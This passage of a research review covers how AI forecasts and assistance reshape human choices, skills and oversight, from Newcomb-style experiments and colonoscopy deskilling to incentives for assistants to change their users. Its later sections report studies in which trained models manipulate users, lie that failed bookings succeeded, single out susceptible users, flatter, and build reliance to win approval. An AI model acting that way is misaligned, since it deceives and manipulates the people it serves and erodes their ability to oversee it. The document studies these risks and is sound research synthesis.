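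*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why a company might not notice that its stable model is not the best one. The company can check that a model is stable using only the data that the model's own use produced. To check that the model is the best one, it would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data that the alternative would produce, and it has never seen most of that data. For example, if the assistant's forecast for a user is 0.15, the company has no record of how the same user behaves with a forecast of 0.85.

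The same process could occur without invitations. For example, an AI agent could set it off by displaying a forecast of its overseer's next approval, made by a model trained on the overseer's past decisions.

### How to measure the response

The formulas can be used to work out what follows from a given response, but not how real people respond. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when a company could learn this from its own records. It generally can't if the assistant always shows the same forecast in the same situation. If the forecast is 0.6 before every work dinner, the user in the example leaves the same record as someone who would accept 60% of the dinners regardless of the forecast.

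Random variation in the forecast separates the two. If the assistant sometimes shows 0.2 and sometimes 0.8 before similar dinners, the user in the example accepts 40% and 70% of them respectively. The sensitivity is then:

s = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

The indifferent user accepts 60% in both cases, so s = 0. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that rounding can also help. If the assistant shows only "likely" or "unlikely", two almost identical dinners may get different labels, and a sharp difference in the user's answers suggests that the label had an effect. These methods work only if the company records which forecast the user saw.

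Even a company that cares only about accuracy does worse if it ignores how users respond to forecasts. If an assistant has been showing 0.6 and its designers raise the forecast to 0.9, the user will accept 75% of invitations, though the designers may expect the rate to stay at 60%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that, when behavior changes linearly with the forecast, the extra loss from ignoring this response grows with the square of both the user's sensitivity and the change in the forecast.

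### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

In these models the user sees a forecast and responds to it. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change their choice when they know only that an AI has made a prediction. Its four online studies, with 1,305 people in total, used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle philosophers use to compare theories of rational choice.

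Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Participants don't know the prediction when they choose, but they know that the contents of box B can no longer change.

| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

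Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. In the first study, 41 of 100 people still gave up the guaranteed dollar and took only box B. When a random spin of a wheel, rather than a prediction, determined what went into box B, 26 of 100 did so.

None of the four studies used real predictions. In the first, the software "predicted" box B every time, so box B always held $3, and everyone in the AI group who did not take box A gave up a dollar and gained nothing. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, but they did show them a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the mouse pointer.

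The second study, with 601 people, did not use the robot. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted. The chat made no clear difference, as 42% left the dollar after it, compared with 45% when the task instructions merely mentioned an AI system. Only 15.3% left it with a random generator.

Across the two studies, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people left the dollar. The average also combines rather different odds ratios, which the published percentages put at about 2 in the first study and about 4.3 in the second, mainly because fewer people in the second study's random groups left the dollar. There is good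 evidence that the prediction made people more likely to leave the dollar, but the size of the effect is less certain.

In Naito and Shirado's explanation of this effect, predictive binding, people assume that the AI can predict what they expect to do, and they treat their actual choice as carrying out that expectation. They therefore expect the prediction to match their choice. A person who takes only box B expects to find it full, and one who takes both boxes expects to find it empty.

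They argue that leaving the dollar need not be irrational. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right with probability q, whichever choice they make. The expected payoffs are then:

only box B: 3q

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − q)

Taking only box B pays more if q is above two-thirds. The standard objection is that the choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so the participant should take the extra dollar however accurately the AI predicts. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right, so the choice alone does not prove that someone reasoned badly.

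But the participants' own estimates fit this defence poorly. In the second study, their average estimate was that the AI would be right about 62 or 63 times in 100. By this reasoning, at 62% accuracy, box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. People who left the dollar did not give significantly higher estimates than people who took it. Some of those who left it may have trusted the AI enough to justify their choice, but the calculation does not seem to explain the choices of the whole group.

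Naito and Shirado take the similar estimates as a sign that much of the effect came from the second part of their explanation, the wish to act as expected. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effect itself. In the best-fitting statistical model, the tendency was stronger with the AI than with the random generator, but with only an 83% probability that the difference was real. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to leave the dollar, as were those who knew more about AI. Beliefs about free will made no detectable difference.

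### Human experts and repeated predictions

The effect is not specific to AI. In the third study, 303 people read three short stories with the same structure as the boxes. In one, a phone company has already used a prediction of a customer's data use to decide whether the customer gets a cheaper plan for light users. The customer doesn't know the result and must choose whether to claim a coupon for free extra data. Declining the coupon cannot change the company's decision.

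People made the choice equivalent to leaving the dollar in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. These decisions were imagined, with no money at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to real ones. They still suggest that people respond to any predictor, human or AI, that they believe knows what they will do.

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% in the first round to 69.3% in the last because more of them took both boxes.

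Naito and Shirado rightly call this a self-fulfilling dynamic, but predictive binding need not be the cause. In this group, box B was always empty. Anyone who took only that box earned nothing, and could learn to take both boxes and get at least a dollar. Ordinary learning from rewards would produce the same rise in accuracy.

Two other results are harder to explain that way. In the last round, 30.6% of this group still took only box B, twice the share in the second study's random groups, though people in those groups chose only once. When the AI always predicted that people would take only box B, the share who did so stayed about the same over the five rounds, even though taking both boxes would have earned them another dollar each time.

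These experiments differ from everyday use of an assistant because the participants' pay depended on a prediction they never saw before choosing. They stood to earn more if they were the kind of person who takes only box B, so they had a reason to act like one. An email assistant that predicts a short reply usually offers no such reward. The phone company in the story does, and an insurer or employer that treats people according to what it expects of them might too.

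### When people see a prediction and resist it

People may also want to prove a prediction wrong. Reactance is psychologists' term for the discomfort people feel when something threatens their freedom, which can drive them to do the opposite. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) looked for reactance by showing people an AI's real predictions before they chose.

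Researchers recruited 754 people in the United States and Britain for a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split 200 points, worth £2, with a stranger who has no say. A model trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments predicted from each person's age, income, education and similar details whether they would give at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. One group saw the prediction, in the form "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points". Another group was told that the AI existed but saw no prediction.

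In a study by Gorny and colleagues, people who saw an AI's prediction of their gift gave less, sending 31.46% of the money on average, compared with 35.83% in the group without one. Most of this change seems to have taken place inside the predicted ranges. The researchers had expected people to move away from what the AI predicted, but on the whole they did not. Gifts fell below the predicted range by an average of 4.3 percentage points among people who saw the prediction and 2.9 points among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

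A record of correct predictions would not show that a prediction had changed what someone did. Someone who would have given a stranger 100 points might see that the AI predicted "51 to 100" and give 80. The prediction is correct either way, but the stranger gets 20 points less.

Reactance is only one possible reason for the smaller gifts. Gorny and colleagues raise the possibility that people inferred from the range that a gift well below half was normal, and so felt free to keep more. They found no significant differences between the groups in what people thought others would give or what they considered appropriate, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. Giving less also left people with more money, so it is hard to tell defiance from self-interest in this game.

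The best evidence for reactance comes from people who scored above the median on a questionnaire of how prone they were to it. Among them, those who saw the AI's prediction fell 3.6 points further below their predicted range than those who did not. People with lower scores showed no significant effect. This was an exploratory analysis of 346 people, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

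In a third version of the experiment, a human "expert" had decided whether participants would see the prediction. The experts were three earlier participants who used AI tools at least weekly, and one of them had rejected the tool. People whose expert had approved it behaved much like those who got the prediction directly. People who learned that the expert had withheld their prediction departed furthest from the predicted range. Their gifts fell 6.9 points below it on average, although only one of the two statistical tests found a clear difference from the group without predictions. These people could not have been defying a forecast they had not seen, and Gorny and colleagues suggest that they resented the expert's decision and were unkind to the recipient in turn.

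The AI was also not very accurate. It was right about 62% of the time in testing, but it could apparently have done better by predicting the middle range for everyone, since about 70% of the decisions in the data fell there. People might react more strongly to a more accurate forecast. Gorny and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Hannah and colleagues in which participants chose between pairs of card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often when they believed the test was moderately or highly accurate than when they believed it was poor. However, those predictions were invented, and participants had nothing at stake beyond their preference for one card over another.

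If some people follow forecasts and others defy them, the effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose an assistant shows all its users the same forecast p, the probability that they will say yes. Half of them then say yes with probability 0.3 + 0.5p and the other half with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. Overall, 55% say yes whatever the forecast is. But raising the forecast from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the share who say yes from 40% to 70% in the first half and reduces it from 70% to 40% in the second. To detect these effects, researchers would have to show each person different forecasts on different occasions and estimate each person's sensitivity separately.

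## How reliance on automation changes skill and attention

A forecast can change a choice within seconds, and someone who works with an assistant for months may also get worse at doing the task alone or stop watching what the assistant does. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how both could happen to operators of automated factories and pilots of automated aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

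Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, so the process swings above and below the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

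Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had that experience.

An operator who isn't controlling the process also knows less about its current state. In manual plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond immediately to an emergency has no time for this.

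Bainbridge cites research by Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation usually hands control to the operator when something has gone wrong, and it may have hidden the fault until then by compensating for it. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator.

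Bainbridge also argued that monitoring can be impossible in principle. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't reliably judge which of its decisions to accept. This argument doesn't hold for tasks that are easier to check than to do. For example, someone who couldn't have found a cheap flight can still see that it leaves on the wrong day.

### Telling three effects apart

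Bainbridge's argument combines three effects that researchers now test separately: automation bias, complacency and loss of skill. Automation bias can cause errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system didn't point it out, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. Complacency, which means checking a system too rarely because it has worked well, can also cause errors of omission. Loss of skill means that a person does the task less well without the system, however carefully they try.

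To test for automation bias, researchers give people an aid that is sometimes wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to an event, and everyone had accurate instruments. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

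The classic test of complacency varies how predictable the automation is. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while software dealt with engine faults. The software caught the same share of faults throughout for some people, and for others it alternated between catching most faults and catching only about half. People noticed about 33% of the faults that the consistent software missed and 82% of those that the inconsistent software missed. When people only had to watch the engines, they did well with either. Complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do, as most users of AI agents will. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from too many requests for attention.

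Keeping someone's eyes on the task may not be enough to prevent an accident. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a study of partly automated cars in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but drivers still failed to prevent a crash.

Researchers test for loss of skill by taking the automation away. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes such a test with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. These results support what Bainbridge said about knowledge more than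 what she said about manual skill. But the researchers had not tested the pilots before they began relying on automation, so we can't tell from the study how much ability the pilots had lost.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A study of doctors in Poland included measurements from before they began using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Like a predictive assistant, it draws attention to some possibilities and not others, though it predicts where growths are rather than what the doctor will do.

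*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. After the introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date. The study compared records from roughly three months before the introduction with records from three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software.

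| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused this fall, its measured effect depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was about three points higher than the same doctors achieved on days when the software was off, but about three points lower than before they had ever used it. Randomly withholding an assistant measures only the first difference, because it compares users with how they perform unaided after becoming used to the assistant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

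But AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of the counted colonoscopies in the second period and 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The patients examined without AI were also slightly younger in the second period, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of these patients were men, who have more. Adjusting for sex and whether patients were over 60 did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

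Chance may have contributed too. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if they had just had a few unusually good months. But chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because detection fell at all four centres. Detection with AI on was also lower than in the earlier period, which suggests that something else changed between the two periods, unless the software made up for only part of what the doctors had lost.

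Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have searched less carefully rather than lost skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. They still performed nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they used such software. Data on how long each doctor spent looking would have helped to test this, but the researchers didn't have it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, so the adenomas they missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

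Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the shares before and after AI were about the same, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the software. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

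The Norwegian study had better data than the Polish one, but it didn't count small polyps. If the Polish doctors mostly missed small adenomas, a similar effect in Norway could have gone unnoticed. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the final phase, and one did only 14.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from a Japanese hospital that put AI in half its examination rooms for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better still, and the others did not change.

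A letter about the Japanese study suggests a different harm, that the software distracts doctors by pointing out trivial growths. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The distraction would end when a doctor moved to a room without AI, so a test of unaided skill could not detect it. However, cancers are often large and hard to overlook, so the difference may partly reflect which patients went to which room.

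Together, the three studies do not show that using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy, but they leave a real possibility that it changes how carefully doctors look. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have them all work without it.

### Driving assistance that people stopped sharing the road with

Assistance can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people steered small robot cars over the internet. Two cars approached each other on a single road, and each driver earned more the sooner they reached the other end. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a driver's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

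One group of pairs had no assistance. A second had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it neared an obstacle but left the driver to decide what to do next. A third had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs in each group could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which one driver gave way, without messages | Rounds of taking turns, without messages | Rounds of taking turns, with messages |
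|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

An example with invented payoffs shows why steering had this effect. Suppose a driver earns 3 points for a clear run, loses 1 for leaving the road, and gets 0 for a crash. Without assistance, a driver who expects the other to go straight should give way, because giving way earns 2 points and crashing earns 0. Drivers who take turns giving way alternate between 3 and 2 points, averaging 2.5. Automatic steering replaces the crash with a last-moment swerve, worth perhaps 2 points to each driver. Going straight now earns 3 if the other driver gives way and 2 if not, while giving way always earns 2. Neither driver has a reason to give way first, so both end up with 2.

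Automatic braking gives drivers time to respond to each other but doesn't remove the risk of a crash. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect of assistance depends on whether it supports a person's decision or replaces it. Incentives explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. In another version of the experiment, with both automatic braking and steering, the researchers made a last-moment swerve cost more than giving way, so taking turns would have paid better. Drivers still took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages.

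Automatic steering had benefits too. Among the pairs with messages, it reduced collisions, and drivers earned about 65 cents a round with it, compared with 56 cents without assistance. Many of the unassisted pairs never learned to take turns, so they missed the gains from cooperation and sometimes crashed.

To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers gave 15 more pairs automatic steering for five rounds, then told them it was off and let them play five more. The drivers did not give way significantly more often than expected if the steering had stayed on. They did not slow down or send more messages either. Another 15 pairs started without assistance and quickly stopped giving way once they received automatic steering.

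The effect therefore outlasted the assistance, but only for the remaining five rounds with the same partner. With 15 pairs, the study could also have missed a modest recovery. The drivers had never learned to take turns with this partner, and after five rounds of meeting head-on, each had reason to expect the other to keep going straight, so they hadn't necessarily lost a skill. A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), found that real-world settings made people communicate and cooperate more, but automatic steering outweighed this benefit.

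### Counting right and wrong changes separately

Both the colonoscopy and driving studies compare groups or periods. To see how advice affects individual decisions, researchers can ask someone for an answer, show them the advice and then ask again. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, build a set of measures on this method. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. When there are only two possible answers, four of the patterns involve a disagreement between the person and the AI:

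| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the person |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |

Counting these patterns reveals opposite changes that a net figure would hide. Campagner and colleagues calculate the balance of good and bad changes separately from the number of changes:

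balance = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) / all changes

If a doctor changes ten of 100 answers, seven from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, accuracy rises by four points and the balance is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. The balance would be 1 if every change were an improvement and −1 if every change were a mistake. Another measure, the influence index, is how much more a person agrees with the AI after seeing its advice, excluding agreement expected by chance.

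They applied these measures to four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians. The last two columns below are calculated from the published share of changed answers and the balance.

| Study | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Influence index | Changes to a right answer, per 100 decisions | Changes to a wrong answer, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 | about 5.5 | about 2.5 |
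| X-rays of the spine | 72% | 0.27 | about 17 | about 7 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 0.18 | about 8.5 | about 1.5 |
| MRI scans of the knee | 71% | 0.00 | about 3.5 | about 2.5 |

Doctors agreed with the AI about equally often on the X-rays and the MRI scans, but its advice influenced them most on the X-rays and almost not at all on the MRI scans. The radiologists reading the MRI scans were right 79% of the time before seeing the advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they would often have agreed anyway. The X-ray result comes from only seven doctors and 12 images, so it is much less certain than the endoscopy result, which comes from 274 people.

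In all four studies, doctors resisted wrong advice more often than it misled them. With the endoscopy videos and the MRI scans, they also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. These results seem to contradict the flight experiment, in which students followed most of the wrong instructions. Anchoring on the first answer may explain some of the difference, so advice that comes first could mislead the same doctors more often.

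When the doctor and the AI are both right, Campagner and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance counts the case as a success only if the doctor becomes more confident. A doctor who was already certain can't, so the measure counts the case as a failure. That may be one reason the MRI radiologists scored only 0.28 out of 1.

The method also requires a task with a right answer, such as reading a knee scan. Choosing between a short email and a long one may not have a right answer, so researchers can count how often the user switches to the assistant's draft, but not how many of those switches were improvements.

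### When relying on the machine is worth it

Relying on a good system can greatly improve results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI than without it.

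People can also rely on a system too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on average and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. Doctors who deferred to it more would probably have done better on these cases, though real patients' cases don't come already summarized in writing.

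Whether losing a skill matters depends partly on how often the person has to work without help. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI, 36% with it, and 22% without it after coming to rely on it. If AI is available for a share *a* of patients, the overall detection rate is:

detection rate = 36% × a + 22% × (1 − a)

The doctor's overall detection rate exceeds the original 28% whenever AI is available for more than about 43% of patients. At 95% availability, the doctor finds adenomas in 35.3% of patients. Requiring doctors to keep their old level of unaided skill might then not be worth the effort, unless they could maintain it easily.

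Some skills become unnecessary because nobody has to take over from the automation. Bainbridge noted that if shutting down a process is simple and cheap, the automation can do it without an operator. Likewise, if an AI agent can safely pause halfway through a job, its user doesn't need to be able to finish the job by hand. Many people have stopped memorising phone numbers because their phones store them, and few would consider that a serious loss.

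An overseer needs skill even when the assistant is always available, because the assistant may give no warning when it is wrong. A doctor who can no longer recognise flat adenomas will miss any that the software misses. The average detection rate could hide this loss of skill, since it would keep rising as long as the software found more adenomas than the doctor overlooked.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this problem is especially serious with AI agents, because the user must judge many actions in progress rather than one finished result. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Their argument is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it is weaker evidence that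 overseers will get worse at it over time, since much of the research the paper cites concerns other uses of AI.

Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. The Polish doctors already worked unaided on days when the software was off. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, this practice alone did not prevent it, so overseers may also need a reason to keep looking carefully. Planted errors could provide one by showing them what they have missed.

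## When an assistant gains from changing its user

An assistant can gain from changing its users if its developers train it on what those users later do or approve of. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score. If changing the user raises the score, training can favour the outputs that cause the change, even though nobody wrote that aim into the system. By contrast, nothing in the colonoscopy studies rewarded the software for making doctors less attentive.

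Suppose a company scores an email assistant by the share of drafts that users send unchanged. One version learns a user's style, and she sends 60% of its drafts unchanged. Another writes bland drafts, and she sends only 45% of them unchanged at first. After a few months, she has stopped caring how her emails sound and sends 70% unchanged. If the company compares the latest figures, it will keep the bland version.

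### Changing users instead of predicting them better

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in programs that recommend articles. Like the assistant that forecast invitations, a program scored on how often it predicts a click correctly can raise its score by changing who reads and what they like in ways that make clicks easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift".

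An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what a program learns. A recommender that treats every click as a separate problem never learns that today's article affects who comes back tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and showed that a different training method can reveal it even if the program is scored the same way.

In one test, a program chose in each round whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by one point in the next. The program was trained to maximise only the current round's points, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. These programs often cooperated, because those that had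 cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores at selection time. Companies that test several versions of an assistant and keep the best performers select in a similar way.

In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made click predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation was designed so that showing an article increased interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that selection can strengthen such an effect, but it does not show how real readers respond.

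Another approach was to move each program between copies of its environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### When the user's standards can change

An assistant may also change the standards by which its user judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes those standards as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Most training methods treat this function as fixed, but in the paper's model it can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

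In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would score this at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100 each time. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores, as he gives them, comes out ahead by the third round:

total = −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Bob ends up satisfied, and a company that looked only at his recent ratings would see a success. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how Bob's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence when every best strategy under that objective changes how the user's wants develop.

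The obvious remedy is to count somebody else's judgement, such as Bob's before he met the system. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either rewards influence the person may not want or forbids too much. Six of them show the problem:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
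| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The user cannot legitimately change their mind |
| The user's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the user develop better judgement than that |
| The user's right now, ignoring the future | Tricks that work immediately, such as clickbait, still pay |
| Every judgement the user could come to hold, each compared with having no AI | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

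Giving weight to the user's first judgement can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system benefits from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only after three rounds, so it has no incentive to do this if it plans only two rounds ahead. But clickbait brings an immediate benefit and reduces the user's trust later, so a system needs to plan further ahead to avoid it.

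Carroll and colleagues would allow some influence, since people go to a tutor or a therapist to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) later proposed an influence budget that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Like any measure of influence, the budget needs a baseline, and the paper notes that the right baseline depends on culture and context.

An assistant can also keep following a user's old preferences without any incentive to. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on simulated conversations spanning months, in which a user's preferences changed after events in their life. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than random mistakes would explain. If a user accepts suggestions based on their old preferences, the assistant may slow a change already under way.

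### Training on approval

Developers can easily measure users' approval with a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. The models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement, and to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly.

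Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Filtering out the worst conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began discouraging users from booking at all. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and offensive language. Williams and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards and did not involve real users, so the results show what training on flawed approval can produce, but not how often it does.

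Real users' ratings contributed to a well-known failure the following year. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and that the changes weakened the main one.

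OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. But Bob was satisfied in the long term too, and a longer period gives a system more time to gain from changing someone.

Developers have since found other faults in these ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot in public use, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. They also tend to rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scores long answers above useful questions. The developers use these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies, and do not train the chatbot directly on them.

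Approval may not be the main source of flattery, though. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, attributes flattery to preference ratings that reward agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it mainly to earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Both can be partly right. Williams and colleagues started with a model that already agreed with users' political views fairly often, and training on approval made it agree more. If most flattery comes from the earlier stages, removing the thumbs-up data would leave much of it in place.

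### When building reliance pays

An assistant may gain if its user follows advice more often, even if the user's opinions don't change. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an assistant that can only give advice. Researchers have long discussed such systems as a safe design, because the user is always free to ignore the advice. Oberman objects that users have this freedom in any single exchange, but can lose the habit of using it over many. A driver may check an assistant's directions at first, but a year later follow every turn and be unable to find the way alone.

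In the model, reliance (r, the share of choices that follow the assistant's advice) changes after each message:

r(next) = (1 − d)r + h(1 − r)

Here h is how much the message builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance decays. The factor 1 − r means a message has less effect on someone who already follows most advice. If h and d are both 0.01 and every message builds reliance, r levels off at h/(h + d), or 50%. Without decay, r keeps rising towards 100%.

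The assistant's score is the user's approval:

approval in a round = quality of the message + k × r

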